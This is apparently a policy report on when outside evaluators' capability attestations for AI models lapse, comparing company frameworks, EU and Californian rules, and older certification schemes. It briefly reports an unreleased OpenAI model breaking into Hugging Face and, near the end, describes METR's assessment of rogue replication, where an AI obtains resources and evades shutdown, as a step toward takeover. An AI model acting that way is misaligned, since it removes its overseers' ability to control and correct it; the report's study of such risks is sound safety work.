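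A later test is still useful. Suppose a year after M's release, a tester fine-tunes it to 65% within the attested budget. The evaluator should then void the claim. In response, hosting sites can remove copies, companies that use M can add safeguards, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders more carefully. Other developers may decide not to release similar models. These steps don't prevent people who already have M on their own computers from using it.

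Open weights make re-testing easier, because anyone who keeps a copy of M can test the same weights years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Outside researchers can also try methods that the original evaluator had no time for.

A bad test result can prevent a release only if it arrives before publication, so Tse and colleagues list a change in how a model is released as a reason to re-test it. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered wider access, including through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. During the earlier stages of such a release, an evaluator could fine-tune the exact checkpoint that the developer plans to publish, while the developer can still withhold it.

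## Which re-testing triggers do company frameworks and laws already set?

Company policies, a European code of practice and a Californian law all set conditions under which a developer should reassess a model. Most let the developer judge whether a change is big enough, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from the fixed numbers they once used. The rules also concern the developer's own reports, and none of the triggers described here cancels an outside evaluator's attestation.

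### The rules side by side

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The lead drafters assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

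Anthropic rewrote its main policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the last version before the rewrite, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

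| Rule | What sets off a new assessment | Number attached | Who decides | What happens to the earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, light tests | Trigger points that the developer chooses | None | Developer | Stands unless the results call for a fuller assessment |
| EU Code, full reassessment | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risks | None | Developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Developer updates its report and logs the change |
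| EU Code, periodic report | Time, for a developer's most capable models | Six months, with exceptions | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Developer updates its report and logs the change |
| European Commission guidelines | Another company modifies the model | More than a third of the original training compute | The company that modifies it | That company takes on a provider's duties |
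| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Better test results, or accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | Anthropic | Anthropic makes a new comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Periodic Risk Reports | Depends on the reporting schedule | Anthropic, with outside review as an aim | The next Risk Report replaces it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment that might reach a threshold | None | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | It may be "no longer reasonably applicable" |
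| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A material change, or a regular decision | Six months | OpenAI | OpenAI updates its report if it considers this necessary |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | None | Developer | Developer publishes a new report |

### What the EU Code requires after a change

Under the Code, a developer runs light tests, such as automated question sets, throughout a model's life. The developer chooses the trigger points for these tests and must justify them. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute (the computing a model uses while working on a task) or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. If a light test gives a worrying result, the developer must widen the assessment.

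A full assessment is due before release, and again whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for instance through more post-training, extra tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model differently or build it into new systems.
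- The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests or greatly improve testing methods.
- One of the conditions that the developer itself listed in advance comes about.

The example about testing methods covers cases in which the model has not changed. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If FrontierMath had been a dangerous capability test, developers who had relied on it would have had to revisit their assessments.

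When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. After other triggering events, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. The developer must also update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless nothing about the model has changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month. Once an older model is no longer among the developer's most capable, only events can trigger a new assessment, even if many customers still use the model.

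The Code's closest equivalent to an expiry clause is its requirement that the developer list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. The developer sends this list to the AI Office in its full report, but the public gets at most a summary, which need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Someone relying on an outside attestation may therefore never learn which events the developer expects would make the findings out of date.

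A developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This avoids pointless work, but it lets the developer decide that an outside evaluator's old result still applies to a changed model. The evaluator may disagree and have no formal way to object.

The Code requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release, both to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who still has this access could repeat an old test without waiting for the developer to declare a material change. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days.

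### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A full assessment of every small model would be wasteful, so the Code relaxes several duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk.
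- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that passes for every risk is exempt from the six-month update and outside evaluation, and the developer needn't publish a summary of its report. This is reasonable for a compressed copy of an assessed model.

The rule also guards against many small updates adding up to a large one. A reference model released since the Code was published must have gone through the full assessment itself, so a developer can't easily compare each update with the one just before it.

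The Code's comparison with a reference model has two weaknesses. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment, as long as the developer has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the comparison uses light benchmarks, which are the tests most likely to miss what a model can do with a good scaffold or a large budget. The Code does require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, which should stop a developer from calling two versions equal because ten runs of each showed no significant difference.

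### The one-third rule for companies that modify a model

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, with legal duties for the modified version. As a rough test, the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure, it can use a third of the AI Act's threshold for models presumed to pose systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

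The Commission's threshold is far more compute than a dangerous modification needs. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. If the hypothetical model M had open weights, an attacker could spend the whole $1 million fine-tuning it and remain well below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues needed only about 17 hours on two processors to teach their small filtered models the missing biology.

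The one-third rule is meant to assign legal duties, and it spares small companies that adapt a model for ordinary business purposes. It does not indicate whether an attestation is out of date.

### Anthropic's move from fixed numbers to Risk Reports

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had the most concrete triggers of any rule in the table. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model to see whether it was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. It counted as notably more capable if either of these was true:

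- On automated tests in the risky areas, it had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic said it used calendar time for the second condition because it had no measure of how much these improvements added. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at his discretion. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

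Models were always compared with the last one to be comprehensively assessed, so small gains could not add up unnoticed. In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

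Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied on periodic Risk Reports, which describe the risks from its models, including how capabilities and safeguards fit together. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review them. The reports cover more than the old capability assessments did because they weigh the overall risk. But each report describes the risks only at the time of publication, and a model can change before the next one.

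Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. If one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

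The collective action argument is about expensive safeguards and pauses. It is a much weaker reason to give up a fixed re-testing trigger, since a company can re-test its own model without letting competitors get far ahead. A better reason is that nobody knows which tests will be informative a year from now. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold.

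### When the threshold changes instead of the model

Anthropic's rewrite also changed the thresholds. In the 2025 policy, the lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In the 2026 policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

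An old statement that a model was below the entry-level threshold still supports the claim that it could not replace the whole research staff, because a model that could do that could also do a junior researcher's job. But a new statement that a model is below the 2026 threshold does not show that it couldn't replace a junior researcher.

Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An attestation that places a model "below Anthropic's threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the version number.

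### OpenAI's two frameworks

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, also set a numerical trigger, calling for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such figure, and its change log doesn't mention the removal. OpenAI does say there that advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities "without as much training" as before, which would make growth in training compute a poor warning sign.

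The 2025 version covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a fine-tuning service, a release of the weights or a major new feature, if it makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". This is the clearest recognition in either company's policy that a capability finding can stop applying even if the model's weights have not changed.

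Another example in OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have increased, and it may not look for an increase it doesn't expect. A footnote adds that models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Fine-tuning can increase capability, though compression rarely does.

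In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions. A board committee can review these decisions and the full board can reverse them, but no outsider has a vote.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework follows the EU Code closely, but the wording is looser in several places:

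| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests | The developer will run them at suitable trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Six-month rule | The developer provides an updated report | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not *materially* changed |

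The last difference matters most for scaffolds and tools. Suppose OpenAI connected M to a new tool five months after its last report, without retraining M. The new tool changes M's affordances, so the Code's exception doesn't apply and an updated report is due at six months. OpenAI's wording would let the company skip the update if it decided that M's own capabilities had not materially changed. The framework is a public summary, and OpenAI would still have to meet the stricter terms to comply with the Code. But a reader who has only the summary can't tell which terms the company follows.

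Both of OpenAI's documents treat a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do, "rather than a ceiling". The company still has to decide whether a model is below a threshold, and it does this partly by treating the model as having crossed the threshold when it can't rule that out. It did so in August 2026 for its Astra model, whose hacking skills it thought might have reached the "Critical" level.

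### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and immediately began requiring monitoring whenever anyone inside the company ran the model with tools. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The first finding was superseded after 25 days, so a six-month re-testing schedule would have been too slow to catch the change.

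Astra was one of two reasons for a wider revision of OpenAI's safety rules. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face by another of the company's unreleased models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concludes that the company needs a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework, covering training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision had already begun.

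By November, OpenAI had tied its safety reviews to the stages of a model's development and release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a research stage in a sealed environment, internal use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards along with the model. These reviews catch problems before a model reaches more people, whereas a test shortly before release would catch them too late. But the last required review is for external release, and many of the changes that make an attestation out of date happen afterwards.

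OpenAI has also proposed an industry-wide rule that would require developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better predictions. It would allow precise comparisons of new models with little compute, but, like training compute, it would miss capability gains from a new scaffold or a bigger token budget.

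### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

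The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that the law requires, but the framework gives no specific criterion for a substantial modification. Its rule on material changes applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act. For other models, it says only that releasing an updated version may lead to a light test.

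The law also requires developers to review their frameworks every year. A company can complete this review and find its procedures adequate without re-testing any model.

Lawmakers took much of this approach from the companies. GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This borrowing helps explain why the legal triggers are as open to interpretation as the voluntary ones.

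### How well does growth in compute work as a trigger?

A fixed multiple of training compute is easy to check and hard to argue with. It also works well if training is the only thing that changes. Suppose M's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, as in the earlier example. An increase by a factor F then adds

10 × log₁₀ F

points. A fourfold increase adds about 6 points, so Anthropic's old trigger would have led to a new test while M still had 14 of its 20 points of margin left.

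But the right multiple depends on how far the model scored below the threshold, so a single multiple for every model and test is too strict for some and too lax for others. If M had scored 55%, 5 points below the threshold, an increase of about 3.2 times would have been enough to reach it, and a fourfold trigger would have come too late.

Training compute also doesn't measure the effect of changes made without training. Few-shot prompting improved a small version of GPT-3 more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by expressing improvements in test results as compute, but those results could reflect a better prompt only if the testers used it.

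### Calendar dates and sudden jumps

A six-month limit is a sensible backstop for unreported changes, but it works only if progress is slow enough for the margin to last. For M's 20-point margin to last six months, M must gain no more than 3.3 points a month on average. If its developer completed a reinforcement learning run like either of Xiaomi's in the first month after the test, only 3 to 6 points of the margin might remain for the other five months.

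Several of the cases described earlier would have slipped past both a compute trigger and a six-month date:

| What happened | Growth in training compute | Six-month date | "Material change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different scaffold raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% | Missed | Missed, since both results came out on the same day | Caught only if the developer treats the new settings as a change |
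| A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" | Unknown | Missed, as AISI's two reports came a month apart | Caught if the developer judged the gain material |
| A larger token budget let models solve another 8% of AISI's hacking tasks | Missed | Missed if users raise the budget soon after the test | Caught if the developer raises the limit, but not if users simply spend more |
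| METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes | Missed | Missed, because METR re-measured it within six months of release | Caught by the EU Code, which covers better testing methods |

Shorter intervals would catch more, but they would take a lot of evaluators' time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who repeated such a test every two months would spend about half their time on a single model.

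### Who judges what is material?

Of the three, only a rule based on material change can cover every row of the table. It can trigger a re-test for new tools, incidents and faults in the test without requiring one after trivial changes. The developer is also the obvious party to apply it, since it knows what it has changed and outsiders often don't.

The developer also pays for a new assessment, and under the EU Code it cannot make a deliberate change until the assessment is complete. A company that wants to release an update soon therefore has a strong reason to judge the change immaterial.

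The Code limits this freedom better than the other rules. Its test is whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been undermined, and a regulator can dispute the developer's answer. It has developers compare the model with that original case rather than with the previous version. For the most capable models, the six-month update also limits how long a wrong judgement can go uncorrected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and SB 53 set no date for re-testing a particular model as a backstop to the developer's judgement.

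All three kinds of trigger would be more useful if they depended on how far below the threshold the model scored. A 5-point gain matters little if the model was 40 points below, but it would push a model that was 4 points below over the threshold. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for tests that underestimated the model, but it doesn't require the developer to base its triggers on how much of that margin is left.

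### Does an outside evaluator's statement ever lapse?

Under these rules, when a finding goes out of date, the developer writes a new report. The EU Code can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks have become unacceptable, but it has no procedure for withdrawing an evaluator's statement about that model. The developer attaches any available outside reports to its own report, which it later updates with a version number and a list of changes.

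Suppose an evaluator attests in January that M scores below 60%, and the developer adds web search in March. The developer reassesses M, finds that it now scores 58%, and sends an updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The developer has followed the Code, which doesn't require it to tell the evaluator or anyone who relied on the attestation. The January attestation is still on the evaluator's website, although M's margin below the 60% threshold has shrunk from 20 points to 2. Unless the evaluator's contract requires the developer to report such changes, the evaluator may learn of this one from the public summary, if there is one.

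## How do older certification schemes deal with a product that changes?

Regulators who certify secure software, encryption, medical devices and aircraft have rules for products that change after approval, and financial auditors have rules for facts that emerge after they sign a report. An AI evaluator could borrow much from them, including public status lists and a duty to warn readers when a statement is no longer reliable. Their methods for deciding which changes are too small to matter are far less useful, because a small change to an AI model can have a large effect.

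### Common Criteria: an impact analysis by the developer

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Each certificate covers one version of a product. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rulebook shared by countries that recognise each other's certificates, explains what happens when the developer changes that version.

The developer writes an impact analysis report describing every change since the certified version. To find what each change affects, the developer goes through the original evidence, such as design documents, tests and the vulnerability analysis. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the impact is minor or major. After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report of what changed. After a major change, an independent evaluator must retest the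 product, reusing any old results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

The rules give examples of minor and major changes but no fixed method for telling them apart. CCDB warns that a change to a very small part of a product can greatly affect assurance, and that nobody can predict how far the effects of a bug fix will reach. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, the agency that runs Japan's national scheme, tells developers to check the total change since the originally certified version as well as the latest change. Approval of a minor change doesn't extend the certificate's validity, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

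An impact analysis would work well for an AI attestation. If the developer of the hypothetical model M added web search, it could report the change and list the affected test conditions. The evaluator would then decide whether the claim was still valid. Under most of the AI laws and company policies, the developer makes that decision itself.

But the analysis would need new measurements. An engineer can often trace a changed component to the documents and tests that concern it, but nobody can do this for a model's weights. If a developer argued that further training on coding had left M's knowledge of biology unchanged, that would be little more than a guess until someone ran the biology test.

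### When the product stays the same but attacks improve

Approval of a minor change does not cover attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. Common Criteria has a separate procedure for these, called re-assessment. The original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product using current attack methods, including new break-in attempts where necessary. This is very close to re-testing an unchanged AI model with better elicitation.

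The company that asked for the re-assessment chooses whether to publish the report, and its choice affects the certificate:

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| The product still resists attack at the certified level | The certificate lasts longer | No change |
| The product no longer does | The certificate stays valid, but the level now reached becomes public | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to an archive |

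The company can't keep its certificate while hiding a bad result, but if it expects one, it can choose not to ask for a re-assessment. An AI attestation should therefore let the evaluator start a re-test without the developer's request. The evaluator also shouldn't let a failed product keep a valid certificate, as this scheme does, because a reader who checks only whether the certificate is valid would miss the failure. If M failed a re-test, the evaluator should mark its old ceiling claim void or limited and put the new score beside it.

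### FIPS 140: which changes earn a new end date?

FIPS 140 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint American and Canadian programme issues the certificates. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024).

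A later edition, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), lists twelve kinds of submission. Five of them show how the required testing grows with the change:

| What the vendor submits | What the laboratory tests | End date |
|---|---|---|
| New contact details or corrected wording | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Code changes that do not affect security | The requirements affected, after confirming that security is unaffected | Unchanged |
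| A fix for a published vulnerability | The requirements affected, plus a set of standard tests | Unchanged |
| Changes to less than 30% of the security features | The requirements affected, plus the full set of standard tests | New |
| A new module, or larger changes | Everything | New |

The 30% limit applies separately to several categories. For example, a vendor that changes two of ten approved security services has changed 20% of that category. AI has no useful equivalent, because counting the changed parts would not have predicted the large effect that Taylor and colleagues got from training on a single correct answer.

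The rule on end dates is easier to apply to AI. A new certificate normally lasts five years, and a vendor gets a new end date only if the module meets all the latest requirements. Small fixes leave the old date in place. If M's developer compresses the model and a short re-test finds no gain, the evaluator should likewise extend the attestation to the compressed version but keep its original expiry date. Five years would be far too long for AI, since several of the changes described earlier happened before even a six-month attestation would have expired.

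### A public list of what is still valid

A public database lists each FIPS certificate as Active, Historical or Revoked. Active is the normal status. A certificate becomes Historical when its end date passes, when one of its algorithms loses approval, or when the module contains another module that has become Historical. Agencies may keep using a Historical module after judging the risk themselves. A certificate can be Revoked if someone finds a security flaw or learns that the vendor supplied false information. Nobody may cite a Revoked certificate as proof of compliance.

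Historical and Revoked differ in much the same way as a suspended attestation and a void one. A vendor or laboratory that discovers a problem must report it to the programme and propose a date for correcting it. The database can change at any time, so NIST tells users to check it instead of relying on the original certificate.

The rule about modules inside other modules would be useful for AI. If OpenAI had later changed its mind about the risks of o3, for example, it would have needed to review its conclusion about gpt-oss, which was based partly on a comparison with o3. When one statement fails, a public list of such dependencies could show readers which others relied on it.

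A status list has the most influence when other institutions act on it. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, requires "current" FIPS validation. In June 2026, its *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) limited "current" to validations with Active status. The decision explains that a module listed as Historical may still work well enough, but there is no guarantee without a recent review. An AI company's customers or insurers could write a similar condition into their contracts.

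Fixed expiry dates can cause problems when many certificates expire together. NIST (2019) scheduled every certificate for cryptographic modules under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to become Historical on 22 September 2026. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission had to issue temporary guidance on these modules to avoid delaying the certification of voting systems. There are too few AI evaluators to re-test many models at once, so staggered expiry dates would be better for AI attestations.

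### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes before making them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025.

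The previous edition, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve first.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

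A plan can cover both updates made by engineers and automatic updates to devices that keep learning. The FDA can require the manufacturer to notify the agency if a device stops working as intended under the plan. The 2024 edition includes a safeguard against gradual drift that applies when a manufacturer gets a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan.

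M's evaluator could use the same idea for routine updates. It might write the attestation to cover compressed versions of M if they score no more than 3 points above the original 40% on a fixed re-test. If the test is secret, the evaluator will have to run it, but both sides will already have agreed what counts as passing.

Advance approval is riskier for further reinforcement learning. A medical plan describes an intended improvement and how to test whether the manufacturer achieved it. But a ceiling claim can fail because of an unintended improvement, for instance if training on coding tasks also makes M better at hacking. The agreed re-test would therefore have to cover every dangerous skill in the attestation, whatever the developer meant to teach.

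### Aircraft: one certificate, amended many times

In aviation, a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the changed design meets the safety rules. The FAA can amend the existing certificate to cover a new variant. It requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete investigation.

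An amended design must in principle meet the latest safety rules. Parts that the change doesn't affect can stay under the older rules, and so can parts for which meeting the new rules would be impractical or add little safety. These exceptions save a lot of work, but they depend on correctly identifying which parts a change affects.

Aircraft type certificates normally don't expire. If a danger emerges in service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect or repair the affected aircraft, or change how they fly them. An AI evaluator can publish a warning just as quickly but has no power to make anyone act on it.

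### How a software change on the Boeing 737 MAX escaped review

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 by amending the same certificate. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

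MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when g-force was high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and dropped the g-force condition. Without that condition, a fault in a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could set MCAS off. It could then activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

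The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. In the same month as the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

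In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. Boeing's certification documents never assessed MCAS as a complete function. The FAA was therefore unlikely to see the combined effect of the larger limit and the single sensor.

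Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and did not raise the rating after the 2016 change. It had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the underlying sensor fault, which would also have set off several confusing alarms. According to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

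In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond. The House report describes an internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

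An AI developer could make a similar mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the evaluator tested M with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, and the developer later raises the limit to 50 million and lets M run commands. The product team knows about the new limit and the security team knows about the commands, but neither tells the evaluator. To prevent this, one person at the developer should have to send the evaluator a full description of the current configuration, including the numbers, after each change. The evaluator should compare the whole description with the tested configuration, because changes that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

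The FAA's response after the first crash also shows the danger of delaying suspension. An evaluator with strong evidence that a ceiling claim is false should suspend the claim while the developer works on a repair.

### Auditors: a duty to withdraw

A financial audit report resembles a capability attestation in that an outsider signs it for readers who can't inspect the company's records. American auditing standards distinguish two kinds of events that occur after the date of the accounts but before the auditor signs. If a customer goes bankrupt after years of trouble, the company probably has to correct its figures, because the debt was already doubtful on the date of the accounts. If a fire destroys a warehouse, the company leaves the figures unchanged and discloses the fire.

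After signing a report on a company's accounts, auditors have no general duty to keep looking for problems. But they must investigate if they learn of facts that existed when they signed and might have changed the report. If those facts would matter to people still relying on the report, the auditors ask the company to inform those people and issue corrected accounts. If the company refuses, the auditors inform its directors, then tell regulators and known readers not to rely on the report.

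If a tester discovered that the threshold had been within M's reach all along, the attestation would have to be withdrawn. A tool that the developer adds later is more like the warehouse fire.

Evaluators could adopt the auditors' duty to withdraw without any new law, but they would need the right to publish a withdrawal, which should be in the contract before testing begins. Otherwise, an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its review of the gpt-oss tests, might be unable to warn readers that an attestation is void.

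Waiting for bad news is less suitable for AI than for financial audits. Accounts describe a past year, whereas people rely on a ceiling claim to know what a model can't do today. New scaffolds and prompting methods appear all the time, so an evaluator who never looks for them will often learn too late that the claim has failed.

### Capability can rise while the product stays the same

When a manufacturer changes a product, most older schemes have the manufacturer or an authority classify the change, and the classification determines how much testing is necessary. For AI weights, a short re-test has to come before the classification, because nobody can tell whether a change is minor without measuring its effect.

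Changes outside the product are even harder to handle, since there may be no manufacturer's report to start the process. FIPS 140 partly solves this problem. When an encryption algorithm is no longer considered good enough, the programme can move every certificate that relies on it to Historical, even though the modules haven't changed. Evaluators could do something similar when they discover a much better way to run models. After the ARC-AGI-3 results, for example, they could have suspended every ceiling claim based on long tasks in which the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning.

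The FIPS programme announces such transitions in advance to give vendors time to update their modules. AI evaluators could rarely wait that long, because people who want to misuse a model can use a new method for getting more capability out of it on the day the method is published.

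## Has an evaluator put a time limit on its conclusion, and did the conclusion hold?

In its 19 November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that two kinds of catastrophic risk from OpenAI's models would stay low for the next six months unless progress broke from its trend. The conclusion probably held, but METR's tests could hardly have shown a clear breach of the limit it had set. METR has since begun to assess whole companies periodically. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a six-month limit may now be too long.

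### What METR concluded, and about which models

METR looked at two developments that it thinks could come before an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with having no AI help. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets hold of the computers and money it needs to run without people, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR did not assess misuse, weapons, persuasion or the model's alignment.

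Most of the conclusion concerned models that did not yet exist. Both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases anything, so METR asked how capable OpenAI's models might become by the following spring. Its conclusion covered every set of weights OpenAI was likely to produce in six months, whereas a ceiling claim about the hypothetical model M covers one set.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to a 20-hour bound

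METR's forecast had four steps:

1. Start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. Resample the data many times (a bootstrap), each time estimating both this starting point and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.
3. Move the starting point 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
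4. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceed.

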